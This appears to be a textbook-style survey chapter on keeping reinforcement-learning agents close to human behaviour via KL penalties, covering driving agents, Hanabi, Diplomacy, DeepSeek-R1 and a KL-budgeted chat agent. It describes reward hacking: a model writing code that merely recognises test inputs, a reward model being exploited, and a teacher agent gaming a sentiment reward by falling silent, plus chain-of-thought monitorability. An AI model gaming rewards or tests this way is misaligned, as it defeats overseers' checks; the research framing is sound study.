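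Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that cars trained in self-play may learn to pass much closer to each other than human comfort and reaction times allow, because they all react identically. The researchers tried to teach the cars the missing conventions using recordings of human driving. They kept the reward simple, giving 1 for reaching the destination in time and 0 otherwise.

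### A penalty for departing from a cloned driver

Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO) has two stages. The researchers first built a base policy by cloning human driving from 200 nine-second traffic scenes (30 minutes in total) in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used only the path of the vehicle that carried the sensors, since its recorded positions were more accurate than those of the cars around it.

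They then trained a new policy by self-play in the same 200 scenes, with up to 43 cars at once. Every tenth of a second, each car picks one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. The simulator removes any car that collides or leaves the road, so that car can no longer earn its point. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · KL(base, agent),

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, which falls as reward rises. With λ at 0 this is plain self-play, and with λ at 1 it is pure imitation of the clone. For their main results on human-likeness, the researchers set λ to 0.06.

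Penalizing this order of the divergence preserves human habits much better than it excludes actions that people never take. If the agent takes such an action 10% of the time, the penalty is only about 0.105 nats before weighting, as with the thrown cup. If the clone brakes half the time at some point on the road and the agent brakes only 1% of the time, the penalty is 1.61 nats, about fifteen times as much.

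### Driving among recorded people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the agents on 10,000 scenes not used in training. In each test, the agent drove one randomly chosen car while the others replayed paths people had driven. The researchers also trained versions of the agent among replayed drivers, without self-play.

| Training | Goals reached | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
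| Self-play with the penalty (HR-PPO) | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Clone alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Among replayed drivers, no penalty | 71.7% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
| Among replayed drivers, with the penalty | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Among recorded human drivers, HR-PPO's penalty almost halved the collision rate of the self-play agent. The gap was smaller when every car in the test scenes was a copy of the same agent, with plain self-play colliding 8.9% of the time and HR-PPO 6.4%. Replacing the copies with recorded drivers tripled the collision rate of plain self-play and multiplied HR-PPO's by 2.3. The two agents differed most in training scenes where a car's route crossed another's. There, plain self-play collided 40–65% of the time, while HR-PPO's rate stayed within about 5–8 percentage points of its rate among copies.

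The agent trained by imitation alone collided about as often as HR-PPO but reached far fewer goals, which made it a poor driver. The agent trained with both replayed human drivers and the penalty for departing from human actions had the lowest collision rate, so each seems to help.

The penalty also increased off-road driving from 7.0% to 9.3%, partly because of the data. When the researchers replayed the actions they had inferred from the recordings, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. HR-PPO learned to ignore many of these bad actions and left the road in only 2–4% of cases when all the cars in the training scenes were copies of the agent. It still imitated some bad actions, since the off-road rate rose with λ. The order of the arguments in the divergence may have contributed, because it penalises the agent for dropping any action the clone takes, good or bad.

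HR-PPO drove more like people than plain self-play did. At λ = 0.06, its average displacement from the recorded positions was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for plain self-play and 0.31 for the clone. These figures come from the same 200 scenes that supplied the clone's training data, so they may overstate how closely the clone, and HR-PPO, which was held near it, match human driving. In a review of 50 scenes, the researchers saw HR-PPO keep more distance from other cars, which would reduce collisions whether or not anyone could predict its movements.

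Replayed drivers do not react to the agent, so the test can understate or overstate how safely it drives. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it, though a real driver would have slowed down. But the people in the recordings rarely hit each other, so an agent that exactly retraced a recorded driver's sudden lane change would pass safely through the scene, even if nobody on the road had expected it. A low collision rate in replay therefore partly measures how closely the agent's driving resembles the recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky call the replay test an imperfect proxy, and suggest tests with reactive simulated drivers or with people driving in virtual reality.

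### More simulation with the same half hour of data

The 2024 agents were still improving when training stopped after 140 million steps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to train for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They kept the same order of KL divergence and added a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They wanted to avoid tuning a reward by hand, like the nine-term reward used in GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system.

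The researchers varied how much human driving the clone learned from, then tested the agents among replayed drivers in 10,000 new scenes. They separated collisions that an agent caused from those it didn't, such as when a replayed car hit it from behind.

| Human driving used | Goal reached without incident | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
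| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds but off-road driving more than doubled, so the share of trips without incident barely changed. With ten minutes of data, the agent did worse overall than one trained by plain self-play. More data helped, but even with a clone trained on 30 hours of data, the agent drove off the road more often than the plain self-play agent.

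The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed at impact, a common proxy for the risk of injury. It exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the plain self-play agent's at-fault collisions and in 2.0% of a regularised agent's. One reason is that the regularised agents drove less hurriedly, taking 64 steps on average to finish a trip, against 38 for plain self-play, whose discounted reward favours arriving early. The recordings gave the regularised agents a preference for less hurried driving, which the reward did not include.

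Another experiment showed that an agent can do well against replayed drivers without learning to deal with drivers who respond. Agents that trained directly among replayed drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, fewer than any agent in the table. Their rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when their partners were copies that reacted to them. All the methods also did worse in scenes that demanded a lot of interaction. In the 200 most demanding, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

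*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reverses the divergence to KL(agent, base), which does penalise actions that people never take. It also replaces the small clone with a large model of human driving that takes the whole scene as input, and rewards actions to which this model assigns high probability. On a Waymo benchmark of realism, its agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for the paper's own version of HR-PPO. Because *SPACeR* changes several things at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reversing the divergence. The quality of the driving model is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because agents trained with a much weaker model, which scored only 0.64 itself, still reached 0.73.

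When Chang and colleagues rewarded only the log-probability of each action under the human model, the cars concentrated on the most likely human actions and varied less. Realism fell when the researchers sampled from each car's five most probable actions. Pagliarani and colleagues proposed average log-probability as a measure of predictability. A car that always makes the most common human choice should be easier to predict than a person, but traffic of such cars looks less human.

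Realism scores of this kind can also mislead. Chang and colleagues describe a car that scored lower because it legally went straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. If sensor noise made a recorded car appear to leave the road or hit something, agents scored better for repeating the error. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the most realistic agent was an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the agents regularised with 30 minutes of data.

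### Search that stays near human moves

Games allow tests with real partners. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL, which applies the penalty while the agent is choosing a move. The agent first looks ahead and estimates the value Q(a) of each move a. It then picks the distribution over moves that maximises average value minus λ · KL(agent, base), where the base policy is a clone of human players. The solution is

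π(a) ∝ base(a) · exp[ Q(a) / λ ].

Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.1 more. The agent plays B about 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. If the clone gives a move zero probability, the agent never plays it at any positive λ.

This kind of search made play stronger without making it less human. In chess, the top move of a model trained to imitate strong amateurs matched the human choice 53.2% of the time, and search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search raised the match rate from 57.8% to 58.5%. In Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, piKL matched people's orders as often as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA, an agent trained purely by self-play, matched only 29.1% of the orders.

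The search used for chess and Go implicitly applies the divergence with its arguments in the same order as HR-PPO. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form mattered little for their goals of playing strength and agreement with human moves. Their result provides little evidence about safety, because board games have no equivalent of a hazardous action that people never take.

### Hanabi with strangers and experts

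Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. A team can score up to 25 points, and three mistakes reduce its score to zero. Success depends on conventions about what a hint means. For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the researchers built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

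1. They cloned human play from about 240,000 online games, then ran piKL with several values of λ to produce simulated partners of different skill levels.
2. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning to play well with these partners, with a small penalty for moves that the human clone considered unlikely.
3. During real games, the agent searched ahead from the learned policy, staying close to it, to catch serious mistakes in situations that training had not covered.

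The baseline for piKL3 was an agent trained to play well with a model that simply imitated human players. Both agents therefore used human data, but only piKL3 was penalised for departing from human play.

In the first test, 56 people of mixed skill each played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the baseline and 14.5 with the experts. The standard errors were about 1.3 points or more, so the difference between the two agents was not significant. Both agents' learned policies had averaged about 23 points with simulated partners. Some of the drop is because the human testers included beginners, but the scores with simulated partners were also too optimistic.

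The 14 testers who rated themselves as experts scored 23.1 points with human experts, 19.3 with piKL3 and 16.9 with the baseline. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable to each other because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. Staying close to average human play helps less with a group that has its own habits, and the researchers also note that the training games came from a website where fewer experts play.

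In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the baseline (p = 0.097). They got perfect scores in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the baseline (p = 0.058). These results favour piKL3 but are not conclusive. The researchers also had too few games to test its components separately, so the advantage might come from better simulated partners or from the final search rather than the penalty.

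### Diplomacy among six people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. They need allies to get far. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal cooperation through their moves, for example by ordering an army to support a neighbour's attack. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, trained by combining piKL with self-play.

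During training, each simulated player draws a λ from a range of values, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue points. In real games, Diplodocus uses the same kind of mixture to predict the other players' moves, then chooses its own move with a very low λ of 0.0001 (0.01 on the first turn).

At that setting, the penalty on Diplodocus's own moves is tiny. Suppose people almost always make one move and make another about once in a million times. Diplodocus is equally likely to choose either if the rare move is worth λ · ln(1,000,000) more, which is 0.0014 on a scale where the maximum score is 1. At λ = 0.1, the rare move would have to be worth 1.38 more, which is impossible. Jacob and colleagues proved that, in the limit, piKL's divergence from the clone is at most the maximum reward divided by λ. Here that bound is 10,000 nats on a single move, which guarantees almost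 nothing. The human data mainly affect what Diplodocus expects of other players and how it values positions.

The researchers ran 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The agents were two versions of Diplodocus, trained with higher and lower values of λ; BRBot, trained to exploit a human clone with no penalty on its own moves; and DORA, trained by self-play without human data. Each agent played 50 games. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%.

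| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The agent without human data did far worse than the others. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not clearly show that Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot, although Diplodocus had a larger lead against a varied population of other programs (28–29% versus 18%). In both Diplomacy and Hanabi, an agent that learned how people play, but did not have to play like them, came close to the regularised agent. There is therefore stronger evidence that an agent needs to know its partners' habits than that it needs to share them.

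Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like agent and as the one they would most like to work with, though not always the same version. One judged Diplodocus-High the most human-like but least wanted to work with it, because it seemed to be playing for itself. That expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances", but added that an opponent might exploit this. Diplodocus-High also had a predictable habit of proposing the same alliance again to players who had already declined, which another expert found frustrating.

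### Asking people to forecast

Scores in these games are indirect evidence of how predictable an agent is. In Diplomacy, the best strategy may involve some randomness, so that opponents cannot guess the next move. The rate at which an agent matches human moves is more direct evidence, but it measures how often the agent's most probable move is the one a person chose. This rate would equal people's success at predicting the agent only if they made their predictions by asking what they would do themselves.

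Some newer studies ask people to judge agents' behaviour, mostly on whether it looks human. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) built agents from short sequences of demonstrated actions and asked 19 evaluators to distinguish their behaviour from recordings of people. The method made agents more convincingly human. A successor, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), used a similar procedure with 22 evaluators. It ranked 25 attempts for each agent and task by success and human-likeness, and showed evaluators clips from only the best five. Someone working beside a robot also sees the lower-ranked attempts, and has to anticipate each movement.

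In a laboratory study reported in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), 86 participants watched an agent play a board game and predicted which of 36 squares it would choose next. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The agents had not been trained to stay close to human play, so the study provides a way to test whether such training makes agents easier for people to predict, but doesn't show whether it does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used computer programs to make the predictions. Access to an agent's internal plans was particularly useful to these programs, but other drivers at a junction do not have that access.

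The same method would work for cars. Researchers could stop a video just before a junction, ask people what the car will do next, and compare how accurately they predict HR-PPO and plain self-play agents. None of the driving or game teams ran such a test, so it is unknown whether their penalties make agents easier for people to predict.

Designers can also train an agent to be legible, in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense of making its goal clear early. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, give the agent a model of somebody who is trying to work out which of several policies it is following. They adjust the value of each action to

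Q(s, a) + α · ln P(own policy | s, a),

where P is the probability that the observer assigns to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. On a small grid with goals in three corners, the ordinary agent sometimes walked along a wall that led to more than one goal. The adjusted agent chose routes that made its goal clear.

A car that makes its intentions clear to onlookers might slow down for a turn earlier than human drivers do, so legibility can conflict with imitation. However, Persiani and Hellström's observer was simulated and judged actions by the agent's own value estimates, which no real onlooker has.

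## Language models that learn to reason with and without human-readable examples

Cornelisse and colleagues kept their driving agents close to a policy cloned from as little as ten minutes of human driving, whereas a large language model starts out as a clone of trillions of words of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same clone. For the first, R1-Zero, the company applied reward training directly to the clone. For the second, R1, it trained the clone on worked examples that people find easy to read, and then applied reward training. Comparing the two models helps to show what readable demonstrations add and whether their influence survives reward training.

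### A prior learned from many writers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives each possible token a probability. *Pretraining* is behaviour cloning on ordinary text. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The demonstrators therefore included careful writers, careless writers and other language models. DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

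As in any mixture of demonstrators, each writer's weight depends on the state. A question formatted like an exam paper gives more weight to people who answer exams. DeepSeek used this effect by starting every R1-Zero prompt with a short description of an assistant that thinks before it answers.

A language model pretrained to imitate text is a useful exploration prior, because tokens picked at random would almost never form a correct solution. Before any reward training, DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The company credits the mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reward training to select from.

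The selection works by comparison within a group. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks each one. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then gives answer i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive scores and lowers it for the rest. If 2 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct answer scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

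A solution the model writes 5% of the time has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers, while one it writes 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. R1-Zero's training went through its questions only 1.6 times, so a rare solution had little chance of earning reward unless training on other questions first made it more common.

### What R1-Zero learned from reward alone

R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left out worked examples because it hypothesised that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

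Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both of these later scores are well above the average human competitor's. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

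The reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one solution. DeepSeek suggests that the switching happened because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. The prior contained useful steps in both, and the reward did not favour either. Some writer may have taken each step, even though few would have written the whole solution.

### What the readable examples changed

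For R1, DeepSeek began with a *cold start*, fine-tuning the base model on thousands of worked solutions. To get them, the company sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, another language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The demonstrations therefore taught R1 to write up its reasoning in a human style, though the reasoning they contained came largely from R1-Zero.

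DeepSeek next applied reward training, adding a *language-consistency reward* equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the model trained so far, and finished with a second round of reward training. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reward training | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
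|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The cold start began again from the base model, so the fall from 77.9% to 59.0% does not show that the examples damaged R1-Zero. A few thousand examples brought the base model most of the way to R1-Zero's AIME score without any reward. The final R1 slightly outscored R1-Zero on the AIME but scored about nine points lower on the olympiad and four lower on science. Making the reasoning readable may explain part of that gap, but the two models differed in too many other ways to tell, including R1's training on general conversation and writing.

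The cold start mostly affected style. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun, and the model was much better at following instructions even before reward training. DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a model with 7 billion parameters that had the same cold-start data. Without this reward, the model's reasoning drifted steadily away from a single language during reward training, so the readable examples were not enough to prevent the drift, at least in this model. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics score and a slightly lower coding score.

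The stage-by-stage scores don't cover a version of R1 with only one of the two remedies, and they don't measure readability. Even with both remedies, some of the solutions DeepSeek collected after the first round of reward training were still "chaotic and difficult to read". The company discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

### Whether reward training finds new solutions

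R1-Zero's gains could come from solutions that the base model would never have found, or from ones it already wrote occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reward training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one, so pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

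A language model gives every token some probability, so no solution is strictly outside its support. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. The dispute is about which solutions the base model can find in a practical number of attempts.

One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved within k attempts (pass@k) across the whole range of k. Demonstrations from a better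 demonstrator can therefore add solutions that reward training alone did not find.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions lost a verified solution after reward training than gained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to questions that the base model answers correctly only occasionally. In the two-problem example, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail to solve the second problem. When they do, the reward does nothing to preserve the model's ability to solve it, while training on other questions changes the model.

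One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if another language model also judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, a reward-trained model with 32 billion parameters outscored its base model at every k up to 1,024. But lucky guesses do not fully explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved on one benchmark, and found sound reasoning for 24. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

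Another reply is that training can build up a solution from parts. If a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes all five once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the full solution succeeds 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training creates new abilities by combining simpler skills in this way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives an example from a family of synthetic programming puzzles. The starting model solved none of them in 128 attempts, but it solved them all after reward training in stages.

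Results from late 2026 support both sides, depending on the task:

- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems. Reward training raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but at 256 attempts the base model had caught up, with both near 61%. The researchers also let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1.
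- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases.
- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, against 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the reverse happened once.

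In ordinary training on mathematics, reward mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In the puzzle and specification tasks, reward extended what the model could do within the number of attempts tested. The lead in *AuXSpec* shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, so some of it might disappear with more sampling. It is also uncertain how far the mathematics results apply to R1-Zero, because it has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest models Yue and colleagues tested.

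Zhang and colleagues' hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, so the trained model's choices were useful in ways that its own pass@256 did not show. The researchers say this does not establish that reward training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

Even if reward training adds no new behaviour, it can make a rare bad behaviour common. Suppose that in one of every 200 attempts at a programming question, the base model writes a program that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 questions, about 770 questions would have at least one such program among their attempts. If the program passed the tests, training would reinforce it like any other success. The base model has the same weakness as the robot that learned from both careful and careless people, but it learned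 from far more demonstrators.

### Whether a penalty still holds models near their base

DeepSeek's training objective includes a penalty of 0.001 times KL(agent, reference). The reference started as the model that entered reward training, but DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore discouraged sudden changes but did not keep R1-Zero near the base model. DeepSeek explains that the model can move far from its starting point in such long training, and that updating the reference leaves it room to explore.

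Yue and colleagues left out the penalty when they compared training algorithms, to avoid constraining learning, as two earlier training recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, had done. When they added it back with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's range of solutions.

Zhou did better with a more selective version, which held the model near the base model only on questions where correct answers were at risk of being lost. Where the base model gave enough correct answers, training proceeded as usual. This improved both single-attempt and many-attempt scores over ordinary GRPO. These papers show that developers can do without a fixed penalty, but they don't show how many still use one in 2026.

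Without such a penalty, safety depends more on the reward. DeepSeek used exact checks for mathematics and code because it had seen models exploit learned reward models. In one run, the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reward training. A strict limit on KL divergence would not remove the problem, since a model can stay within that limit and still stop responding when it should respond.

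### Reasoning that reads well and reasoning that reveals

People who supervise a model want to learn from its reasoning how it reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates this into *legibility*, which is whether a typical reader can follow the text, and *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Reasoning in a language the reader does not know can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

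DeepSeek's measurements show that reward training can increase language mixing when nothing counteracts it. Language mixing is only a small part of legibility, because a text can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. The measurements also come from a model with 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how legible the reasoning of the largest 2026 models is.

Words such as "wait" can also make a model's reasoning sound like a person stopping to check, but counting them is little help in judging how well the model checks its work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a training run by Yang, reward training halved the number of words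 such as "wait" and "actually", with no change in accuracy on the problems that the model finished both before and after training.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can reinforce reasoning that does not support that answer. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning. But suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and are right 30% of the time. A quarter of the correct answers then rest on flawed reasoning, and they receive the same reward as the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a second model to test whether the answer can be worked out from the written reasoning. As its title indicates, rewarding correct answers does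 not guarantee that a reader can verify the reasoning or that the reasoning influences the answer.

Demonstrations can make this harder to notice. DeepSeek chose R1's first-person style because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but warns that the style may lead them to trust the model too much. The company says the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering, not human-like intelligence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead makes reasoning that observers can use to monitor the model an explicit training goal.

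## A language model that kept to its KL budget and fell silent

DeepSeek let R1-Zero drift a long way from its base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead capped how far another language model could depart from its base policy over a whole conversation. The model stayed under the cap and learned to say nothing. The researchers prove that an idealised learner can stay close to an imitation of a person and still do things the person would never do, and they see the model's silence as a mild, practical sign of this problem.

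### A teacher rewarded for happy students

The agent played a teacher in a written chat that ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral, a pretrained language model close to the state of the art at the time, wrote the student's lines. After each of the student's replies, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. This rating is a typical proxy reward, because students probably sound happier with a good teacher, but a good teacher does more than make students sound happy.

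Mixtral also served as the base policy. The researchers first tried the usual method, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each nat of divergence, but they struggled to find a penalty that worked. When it was small, the reward from a high-reward strategy far outweighed it. When it was large enough to prevent that, the agent never began to learn. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network. At each token, one of the network's outputs sets the share of the remaining KL budget to use. The program then blends the base policy with the agent's own preferences so that the divergence matches that amount. Over the first half of training, the researchers raised the budget for the whole chat from zero to its final value.

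They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

In the transcripts, the 20-nat agent used much of its KL budget in the first few turns to make the teacher's lines empty, and the student's lines became empty too. After that, staying silent added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral predicts that a chat full of empty lines will continue with more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which again added KL divergence basically only once.

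An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but silent exchanges are shorter. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens. A 256-token chat then has room for six ordinary exchanges, which earn 5.4 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16.

The 10-nat agent's KL budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent could not make the student fall silent every time. It still used almost the whole budget to move towards silence.

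The researchers asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 5 percentage points on either side. Reward training made the teacher worse and more predictable. Someone who has watched the 20-nat agent for a few turns can predict the rest of the chat, but no one would have predicted those first turns from knowing only how teachers behave.

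### Why the total matters more than the rate

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that divergence adds up over the tokens of a text. A developer can therefore report the same training run as 20 nats per chat or 0.08 nats per token, and the second number sounds much safer.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether total divergence or average divergence per token matters by training the agents further on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence per token, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. The switch to silence uses up budget only once, and a longer chat leaves more turns after the switch. The researchers therefore advise developers to think about total divergence.

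The distinction matters more as agents work for longer. An average of 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats over a 256-token chat and 4,000 nats over a 100,000-token session.

### What a KL budget buys

Even a base policy that matched the trusted policy perfectly would leave a KL budget surprisingly permissive. Let q be the chance that some harmful event happens during an episode under the trusted policy, and p its chance under the agent. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses a standard rule: sorting outcomes into classes can never increase the KL divergence. With only two classes, "the event happens" and "it doesn't", the agent's total divergence must be at least

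p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If the event depends only on the agent's own choices, the agent can reach this minimum by changing how often the event happens and otherwise behaving as the trusted people do. The table shows the highest chance of the event possible under each budget.

| Chance under the trusted policy | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
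| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 41% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 27% | 52% | 97% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

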